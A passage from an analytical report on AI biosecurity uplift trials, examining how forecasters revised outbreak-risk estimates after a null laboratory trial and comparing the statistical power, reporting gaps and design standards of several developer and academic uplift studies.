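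Of the 77 respondents, 65 took the second survey. Of these, 26 lowered their risk estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median estimate among the 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

In odds, this is a fall from about 1:332 to about 1:499, a factor of 0.67. A single forecaster who made this revision because of the trial alone would be treating its result as 1.5 times as likely if there is no large outbreak in 2028 as if there is one.

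But no single respondent need have made that change, and the median of the 65 individual changes was zero. The median forecast can fall by a third even if most people don't change theirs. Suppose that five people start at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 1%, and only the middle one changes their forecast, to 0.2%. The median then falls from 0.3% to 0.2%. If only the person at 1% had changed their forecast, to 0.4%, the median would have stayed at 0.3%, although the average would have fallen by more.

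The median also depends on who answers. The main text of FRI's post gives 0.3% as the first-round median for all 77 respondents, but a footnote implies that it was 0.2% for the 77 and 0.3% only for the 65 who also answered the second survey. If the footnote is right, leaving out twelve people changed the median by as much as the trial result did. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two surveys, which uses the same 65 people both times.

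The shift towards lower forecasts was probably not random. If the 35 people who changed their forecasts had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of at least 26 going down would have been only 0.3% (own calculation). However, factors other than the trial could also have influenced them. Three months had passed, and the respondents had seen each other's forecasts.

Seeing other people's forecasts can change a forecast for reasons unrelated to the trial. Someone at 5% who learns that most of the group is below 1% may lower their estimate, and someone at 0.001% may raise theirs. Parry and colleagues report that the range of forecasts became notably narrower, which they attribute to both the trial results and the sharing of forecasts. If people had only moved towards the middle of the group, the median should have stayed roughly where it was. Its fall therefore suggests that the trial,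 or some other news, also had an effect. Showing everyone the trial results but only half of them the forecasts would have separated the two influences.

FRI also looked at the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial most accurately. Six lowered their risk forecasts, eight left them unchanged and one raised theirs, and their median forecast fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These people should have been less surprised by the result and so had less reason to revise, yet 40% lowered their forecasts, the same share as among all respondents. With only 15 people, this is weak evidence, but it is another sign that surprise at the trial doesn't fully explain the revisions.

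### Possible updates must average out to the prior

To judge whether the revision was the right size, it helps to know what the forecasters would have done if the trial had turned out differently. Probability theory requires a forecaster's possible updates to be consistent with their current view:

prior = sum over all possible results of (probability of the result × posterior after that result)

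If the right-hand side were higher than the prior, the forecaster would already expect the evidence to raise their estimate, so they should raise it now.

The rule holds for a trial with 36% power and a 5% significance level, given a 50% prior that the stated uplift exists. The trial has a 20.5% chance of a significant result (half of 36% plus half of 5%), which would raise the probability of uplift to 88%. It has a 79.5% chance of a null result, which would lower the probability to 40%. The average of 88% and 40%, weighted by the chance of each result, is 50%, the same as the prior.

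The two updates can differ in size, since a small chance of a large increase can balance a large chance of a small decrease, but they can't both go in the same direction. Someone breaks this rule if they say they would have been alarmed by a significant result from a small trial but learned nothing from a null result in the same trial. Unless they thought a significant result was impossible, they have to lower their estimate at least a little after the null result. A sceptic breaks it too if they would be reassured by a null result but would dismiss a positive one as a fluke.

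### What a coherent forecaster would have done

FRI asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models and the same tasks and number of participants. The median forecast of the 2028 outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did (with 5% in the control group), and 1.3% if 50% did. Respondents seem to have answered these questions in both surveys, and it is unclear from the post's text which survey these medians come from.

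Suppose that a forecaster applies the same three risks to the 2025 trial, and that before it they consider only three success rates possible for novices with AI: 5%, 25% and 50%. If they give these rates probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, they expect about 26% of the AI group to succeed, close to the median forecast of 27%. Their risk forecast should then be

0.25 × 0.3% + 0.5 × 0.7% + 0.25 × 1.3% = 0.75%

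Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded. That result has a probability of about 20% if the true rate is 5%, and about 0.0004% if it is 25%. It is therefore about 50,000 times as probable under the lower rate, and the 50% rate does incomparably worse still. The forecaster ends up practically certain of the 5% rate, and their risk forecast falls to 0.30%. (FRI's conditions were mainly about how often novices with AI succeed, on which the trial is much stronger evidence than on uplift.)

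Forecasters who had expected less from AI would have less to revise. (Own calculation. The first column gives the prior probabilities of success rates of 5%, 25% and 50%.)

| Prior weights | Expected success with AI | Risk before the trial | Risk after the trial | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 50%, 25% (close to the overall median) | 26% | 0.75% | 0.30% | 60% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% (close to the superforecasters) | 16% | 0.52% | 0.30% | 42% |
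| 90%, 10%, 0% (close to the actual result) | 7% | 0.34% | 0.30% | 12% |

By this standard, a typical respondent should have cut their forecast by more than half, so the reported fall of a third was too small for most of the group.

Applying the 2026 conditions to a 2025 trial is questionable, because a forecaster could accept that mid-2025 models helped little and still expect newer models to help more in a 2026 repeat. Most respondents didn't expect this. In the second survey, their median forecast for the AI group's success rate in a 2026 repeat was 7%, and half of them answered between 6% and 7.5%. Weights of 90%, 10% and 0% match that expectation and give a risk of 0.34%, which is still 55% below 0.75%. For the risk to fall by only a third, to 0.50%, a forecaster would need to give a 25% success rate in 2026 about an even chance.

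This calculation starts from 0.75%, but the respondents' actual median in the first survey was 0.3%. Their median forecast assuming 5% of the AI group succeeded was also 0.3%. For both to be right, a forecaster would have to be nearly certain from the start that the AI group would do no better than 5%. That forecaster would have learned nothing new from the trial and shouldn't have changed their forecast.

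After the trial, the mismatch was worse. The overall forecast of 0.2% was lower than the forecasts for all three conditions, although it should be an average of them. Taking medians doesn't explain this, because if every respondent's overall forecast is at least as high as their own forecast for the 5% condition, the overall median must be at least as high as the median for that condition. Rounding, the difference between the two samples, or a belief that a 2026 repeat might find a success rate well below 5% could account for part of the gap. Respondents may also have treated 5% as "no news", repeated their existing forecast for it, and then added something for the two worse results, without considering how much good news should lower the risk.

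One coherent forecaster therefore couldn't hold all the reported medians. A forecaster who starts from the forecasts of the trial should have lowered their risk estimate by about 60%, but one who starts from the forecasts of the risk should hardly have changed it.

### Was a third too much or too little?

The main reason to think the fall was too large is that much of the 0.3% does not come from novices using AI. It includes accidents in professional laboratories and attacks by states or trained biologists, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about those. A null result can lower only the part of the estimate that AI adds.

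If AI-assisted novices accounted for a fifth of the 0.3% risk, removing their contribution entirely would lower the total only to 0.24%. They would have to account for at least a third for the total to fall to 0.2%. If they accounted for half, forecasters would have to lower their estimate of the risk from these novices by two-thirds to reach 0.2%, and if they accounted for four-fifths, by about 42% (own calculation).

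The conditional forecasts suggest how much of the risk respondents attributed to novices. The forecast risk rises by about 0.02 percentage points for each additional percentage point of success in the AI group, slightly faster between 25% and 50% than between 5% and 25%. Extending the same line down to 0% success would give a risk of 0.2%. A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% would then be the right response to learning that AI-assisted novices never complete the core tasks, but four of them did.

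The respondents, however, thought the trial was relevant. Most said that success at its tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to construct an influenza virus, and they lowered their forecasts of that ability notably more than their forecasts of an outbreak. The difference makes sense because making a virus is only one part of an attack, and attacks are only one cause of outbreaks. But a forecaster who attributed much of the risk to AI-assisted novices, and had expected 27% of them to succeed, should have lowered their risk estimate a lot after learning that only 5% did.

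The size of a revision also depends on the year being forecast. METR reports that the trial led several people to revise their estimates of *current* risk "somewhat downwards", and gives this as one of the main reasons the trial was informative. The survey asked about 2028, when attackers will have far better models than those of mid-2025. Someone who halved their estimate of the risk from 2025 models could reasonably change their forecast for 2028 much less.

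A one-third cut looks somewhat too large for the group as a whole, because accidents and skilled attackers plausibly make up most of a 0.3% risk. The argument that the cut was too small depends on a starting risk of about 0.75%, which the median respondent never gave. A respondent who thought most of the danger came from AI-assisted novices should still have cut their estimate by a third or more. FRI could have made the revisions much easier to judge by asking each respondent how much of their forecast depended on AI, then checking whether only that part changed.

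### Good news and bad news

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had asked a similar question of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters in an earlier study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The median expert gave a 0.3% probability to a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. This rose to 1.5% if, in early 2026, an AI system could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions about troubleshooting experiments.

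A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% multiplies the odds by about 5, while the fall after Active Site's trial divided them by 1.5. This difference alone doesn't show that forecasters react more strongly to bad news. If a single test could either raise the risk estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% or lower it to 0.2%, a forecaster who gave the bad result a 1 in 13 chance would be coherent (own calculation).

The rule does limit the probability the experts could have given the bad result. If they gave it 10%, its absence would have to lower their risk estimate to about 0.17% for the average to remain 0.3%. If they gave it 20%, the estimate would have to fall to zero, even though accidents would still happen. The experts' forecasts are consistent with this limit, because in the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent didn't expect AI to reach that level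 until after 2030.

Another pair of their forecasts is harder to reconcile. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, but at 1.5% if AI did well on a written test. This is odd because a high test score only suggests that AI might help people make a virus, while the first forecast assumes that it does. The experts may have thought that a high score also meant more help for skilled attackers. The 1.25% is close to the median forecast in the later survey, which was 1.3% if half of the AI group completed the core tasks.

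FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 matched the best team in April 2025, about five years earlier than expected. If experts had followed their own conditional forecasts, their risk estimates would have risen to about 1.5%. But the first survey about Active Site's trial, conducted after that finding, still had a median of 0.3%, even though its question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage.

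So the actual bad news, o3's score, seems to have left the median unchanged, while the actual good news, Active Site's result, lowered it by a third. If the same people had answered all these questions, this would clearly show that they reacted more to good news than to bad, the opposite of what the conditional forecasts suggest. But different people answered them, and some may not have heard about o3's score. Others may have decided, once models began to pass the test, that it was a poor guide to what people could do in a laboratory. That would be a reasonable view, and Active Site's result later supported it, but it would mean that the 1.5% forecast had never reliably indicated how they would react.

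Conditional forecasts, including the 0.7% and 1.3% for a repeat of Active Site's trial, call for caution because a hypothetical question draws attention to a single piece of evidence. This may make the evidence seem more important than it would in real life, when people can find reasons to discount it. A developer or government that wants to know what a future result should change would do better to write down beforehand how it would respond, including to good news, and check that the possible updates average out to its current estimate.

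The experts also forecast the effect of safeguards. They thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, measures against jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders would together reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. That divides the odds by about 3, whereas the trial result divided them by about 1.5.

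The forecasts for later trials will allow a better test of how people react to bad news. In the second survey, the median respondent expected 11% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2030, only four percentage points more than in 2026. That implies the success rate would grow by about 12% a year (own calculation), which is slow for a technology that had just passed the written virology test about five years earlier than experts had forecast. But forecasters have not always been too cautious about AI, because they overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory.

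Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it is committed to repeating the trial. *Active Site*, a description of research projects for the AI safety training programme MATS, mentions data from 2026. If 19 or more of 77 novices with AI succeeded in a repeat, forecasters who stood by their answers would have to more than double their estimates of the outbreak risk.

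## What the studies share and where they differ

This table compares the main uplift studies. The last column gives the upper end of each study's 95% interval. Uplift above that value is unlikely for the people, task and model tested. Cells are empty where the published results don't give enough information to work out a figure.

| Study | Participants | Unit of analysis | Models from | Outcome | Uplift (95% interval) | Improbable above |
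|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, attack planning | 36 | Team of three | Summer 2023 | Plan score, 1 to 9 | −0.22 points (−1.25 to 0.80) | 0.8 points |
| OpenAI, experts | 50 | Person | 2023 | Accuracy, 1 to 10 | 0.88 points (−0.2 to 1.9) | 1.9 points |
| OpenAI, students | 50 | Person | 2023 | Accuracy, 1 to 10 | 0.25 points | |
| Meta, hacking novices | 31 | Phase of an attack | 2024 | Speed of finishing phases | 1.25 times (0.8 to 2.0) | 2 times |
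| Los Alamos | 10 | Person | 2024 | Finishing on the first attempt | 3 times (0.5 to 20) | 20 times |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 attack plans | 16 to 20 | Person | 2025 | Plan score | 2.5 times (1.4 to 4.4) | 4.4 times |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 with biologists | 21 | Person | 2025 | Protocol score | 1.97 times | |
| Active Site, core sequence | 153 | Person | Mid-2025 | Completion | 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62) | 2.6 times |
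| Active Site, typical task | 153 | Person and task | Mid-2025 | Completion, pooled | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) | 2.6 times |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 | Answer | Mid-2025 | Correct answers | 4.16 times the odds (2.63 to 6.87) | 6.9 times the odds |
| RAND, hacking with chatbots | 157 | Person | 2025 | Completing the easiest attack | 18 percentage points (novices) | |
| Amazon, biology | 139 | Person | | Plan scores | | |

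The intervals for the Active Site study and the joint Scale AI and SecureBio study are the published ones, and the rest are this report's own calculations. The OpenAI interval is the widest that fits the study's footnote. The Anthropic interval assumes that the ± figures are margins of error. Vaccaro and colleagues list the gain from Sonnet 4 in the same Anthropic trial as not significant, which fits that reading better than the alternative.

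### Patterns in the results

AI has helped more with written and computer-based work than with laboratory work. None of the three laboratory trials with published results found a significant difference on its main outcome. But two of them had ten or fewer participants, so nearly all of this evidence comes from Active Site.

OpenAI's trial and the two hacking trials each compared novices with experts. The gaps between the two groups were not all in the same direction, and chance could explain all three. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested experts.

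Refusals probably held back RAND's planning teams, but they can't explain the overall pattern, since the largest uplift came from models that sometimes refused.

Graded outcomes can reveal gains that rare pass-or-fail outcomes miss. With the same people and models, Hong and colleagues found that the AI group did slightly worse on the core sequence but probably got further overall. Results also depend on what the grades measure. Gupta and colleagues found that AI did not improve the science in chemical attack plans, but that revised plans came close to the threshold for material uplift on operational measures.

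### Power, task type or model date

Three simple rules might explain which studies found uplift: studies with enough power find it, studies of written work find it, or studies of newer models find it. This table tests them on the seven results with enough detail. "Positive" means significant without a correction for multiple testing. (The power figures are own calculations.)

| Study | Power | Type of work | Models from | Result |
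|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, attack planning | 50% for one point | Written | 2023 | Null |
| OpenAI, experts | 76% for one point | Written | 2023 | Positive |
| Meta, hacking novices | 83% for a doubling | Practical | 2024 | Null |
| Los Alamos | 14% for a tripling | Practical | 2024 | Null |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | About 85% for a doubling | Written | 2025 | Positive |
| Active Site, core sequence | 24% for doubled odds | Practical | 2025 | Null |
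| Scale AI and SecureBio | About 80% for doubled odds | Written and coding | 2025 | Positive |

The power rule gets six of the seven results right, missing only Meta. The task rule also gets six, missing only RAND, and the date rule gets five, missing OpenAI and Active Site. Seven results are too few to show which rule is best. The rules also overlap, because laboratory trials tend to have less power. The work is slow and expensive, which keeps trials small, and novices rarely succeed at it, which lowers power further.

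Active Site and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested models of the same generation, so model date can't explain why the first estimated a risk ratio of 1.4 and the second about 3.5. Low power isn't a sufficient explanation either, because it widens the interval without systematically pulling the estimate towards 1. The second estimate is about 2.5 times the first (95% interval 1.2 to 5.3, own calculation), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The difference in tasks is the obvious remaining explanation, but the studies also differed in their participants, time limits and number of attempts.

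In the 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI, RAND's teams scored lower with AI by about 3% of the scoring scale, and OpenAI's experts scored higher by about 10% of theirs. The difference has a p-value of about 0.09 (own calculation, which treats the two scales as comparable), so the true uplift could be the same in both studies, with RAND's null result and OpenAI's positive one differing only by chance.

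The Amazon study is a reason not to rely on the task rule. It was the largest study of written plans, yet it found material uplift in only one of four domains. It doesn't refute the rule, because its test was much stricter than an ordinary significance test. To separate the effect of task type from that of model date, researchers could have the same people write a plan for a harmless laboratory task and then carry it out, with some using an older model and others a newer one.

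### Why counting verdicts misleads

Reviewers often summarise a field by counting how many studies found a significant effect. Two invented trials show what goes wrong (own calculation).

| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| People per group | 50 | 500 |
| Successes without AI | 5 | 50 |
| Successes with AI | 10 | 100 |
| Risk ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% interval | 0.7 to 5.4 | 1.5 to 2.7 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.13 | Below 0.0001 |

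Both trials found a doubling, so it would be misleading to count one study for uplift and one against and call the evidence mixed. Even Trial A's counts are about 2.7 times as likely under a doubling as under no uplift, and adding them to Trial B's narrows the interval slightly.

Running more small trials wouldn't make a count of significant results more accurate. If AI doubles success from 10% to 20%, a trial of Trial A's size has only about a 30% chance of a significant result. Ten such trials would involve as many people as Trial B, but about seven would give null results. A reviewer who counted results would conclude that most studies found no uplift, even though the combined data would clearly show uplift.

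Real trials have the same problem. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of nine earlier trials, some of which tested several models, labels two results significant and eight not significant. Yet eight of the table's nine uplift ratios are above 1. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because seven of the nine come from Anthropic and some share a control group. The table also lists two trials of attack planning with Claude Sonnet 3.7. One found a significant ratio of 2.1 and the other a non-significant 1.5, but these results may not contradict each other any more than those of Trials A and B do.

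### Results that are missing

Vaccaro and colleagues found that four of the nine trials were reported only as "not significant", with no effect estimate, while both significant results came with a ratio. So even when developers disclose null results, they tend to omit the numbers readers need to judge how informative those results are.

Besides running the hacking trial on Llama 3, for example, Meta had people plan chemical or biological attacks with and without the model, and reported no significant uplift. According to the same table, it gave neither the number of participants nor their scores, so outsiders can't estimate this trial's power or judge how much its null result should change their risk estimates. The hacking trial is also among the four, but Wan and colleagues published its numbers elsewhere.

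Unreported trials could bias the record in either direction. Researchers may find null results harder to publish, while a developer may prefer to withhold a dangerous result. Suppose outsiders know that a developer ran a trial with 80% power, but hear nothing more. If the developer publishes 90% of its null results and 30% of its significant ones, silence should raise a 50% prior on uplift to 82%. If those rates are reversed, silence should lower the prior to 25% (own calculation with invented rates).

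Outsiders usually don't know that an unreported trial took place. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes run a secure register, with restricted access and an independent review of each trial's methods before it starts. The register would record that a trial existed without revealing its sensitive details.

Registration also matters when interested parties can influence publication, because a public register would make it much harder for them to withhold an unwelcome result. The advisory board that authorised publication of Active Site's trial included a representative from each of two funders. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation.

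### Two sets of rules for future trials

Two papers from 2026 propose standards for uplift trials, but they guard against opposite mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues worry most about missing a dangerous effect. They want 95% power at the 5% significance level, lenient corrections for multiple testing, and uncorrected p-values reported alongside the corrected ones. They would let researchers claim that a null result shows safety only if it passes an equivalence test with limits set in advance.

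*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts more emphasis on avoiding false positives, which could set bad precedents in a young field. Its 33 guidelines cover trials of AI's effect on any kind of human performance. For new causal claims, they require a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, and sample sizes planned accordingly.

That threshold makes sense for a claim that AI improves productivity, where acting on a false positive wastes money. For misuse, it has the same problem as OpenAI's Bonferroni correction.

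The paper's reporting rules are useful whichever mistake is worse. Under these rules, researchers report exact p-values, effect sizes with intervals, and the averages, standard deviations and group sizes needed to pool studies. They also replace "significant" and "non-significant" with graded labels such as "suggestive" and "strong". If OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their trials this way, the table at the start of this section would need far fewer assumptions. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research.

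### The price of a 5% control success rate

Suppose that 5% of novices complete a task without AI and that the smallest uplift of concern is a doubling, to 10%. For 95% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the standard approximation is

people per group ≈ (1.645 + 1.645)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 595

The first 1.645 comes from the significance level and the second from the power. Using Fisher's exact test raises the number to about 640 per group, or 1,280 people in all, more than eight times as many as in Active Site's trial. At Active Site's average cost per participant, a trial of this size would cost about $16 million, although the true figure should be lower because much of a trial's cost is fixed.

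The table gives the numbers for other designs. (Own calculations, all with 95% power and one-sided tests.)

| Design | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5% control rate, doubling | 640 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.005 | 1,025 |
| 5% control rate, fivefold gain | 76 |
| 20% control rate, doubling | 120 |
| Graded score in place of the 5% pass rate | 165 |

If researchers adopted the stricter threshold but kept 640 people per group, their chance of missing a doubling would rise from 5% to about 24%.

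Detecting a fivefold gain, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give, requires 76 people per group, almost exactly the group size in Active Site's trial. That trial was large enough to detect a fivefold gain but far too small to detect a doubling. Calling a trial "underpowered" therefore means little without stating the smallest uplift of concern. A fivefold gain is also impossible on many scored tasks, as it was in Anthropic's trial of Opus 4.

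A trial with an easier task needs many fewer participants, but the table overstates the reduction because it assumes that AI doubles the success rate on both tasks. Doubling a 20% rate requires a larger change in the odds than doubling a 5% rate. If AI changed the odds by the same factor on both tasks, it would raise the 20% rate only to about 35%, and the trial would need about 215 people per group instead of 120. An easier task also limits how much uplift a trial can show, and it may leave out the difficulty that stops real attackers.

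Researchers can avoid that problem with a graded outcome, which measures how far each person gets on the same hard task. Suppose progress follows a bell curve and only the top 5% of people finish. If AI moves the whole curve up by 0.36 standard deviations, 10% will finish. Measuring progress directly uses information from everyone, including those who fail, so about 165 people per group are enough to detect that shift.

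This saving depends on AI helping people equally at every stage, which it didn't seem to do in Active Site's cloning task. A graded score could have counted the AI group's early lead on that task as uplift, even though an attacker who can't finish gains little.

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that uplift on a substitute task predicts uplift on the task it stands in for. In the main text, they suggest that the substitute should explain at least a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. But in the appendix, they would accept a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, which explains only about 6% of the variation. Under that weaker standard, researchers could measure uplift precisely on the substitute and still learn almost nothing about uplift on the dangerous task.
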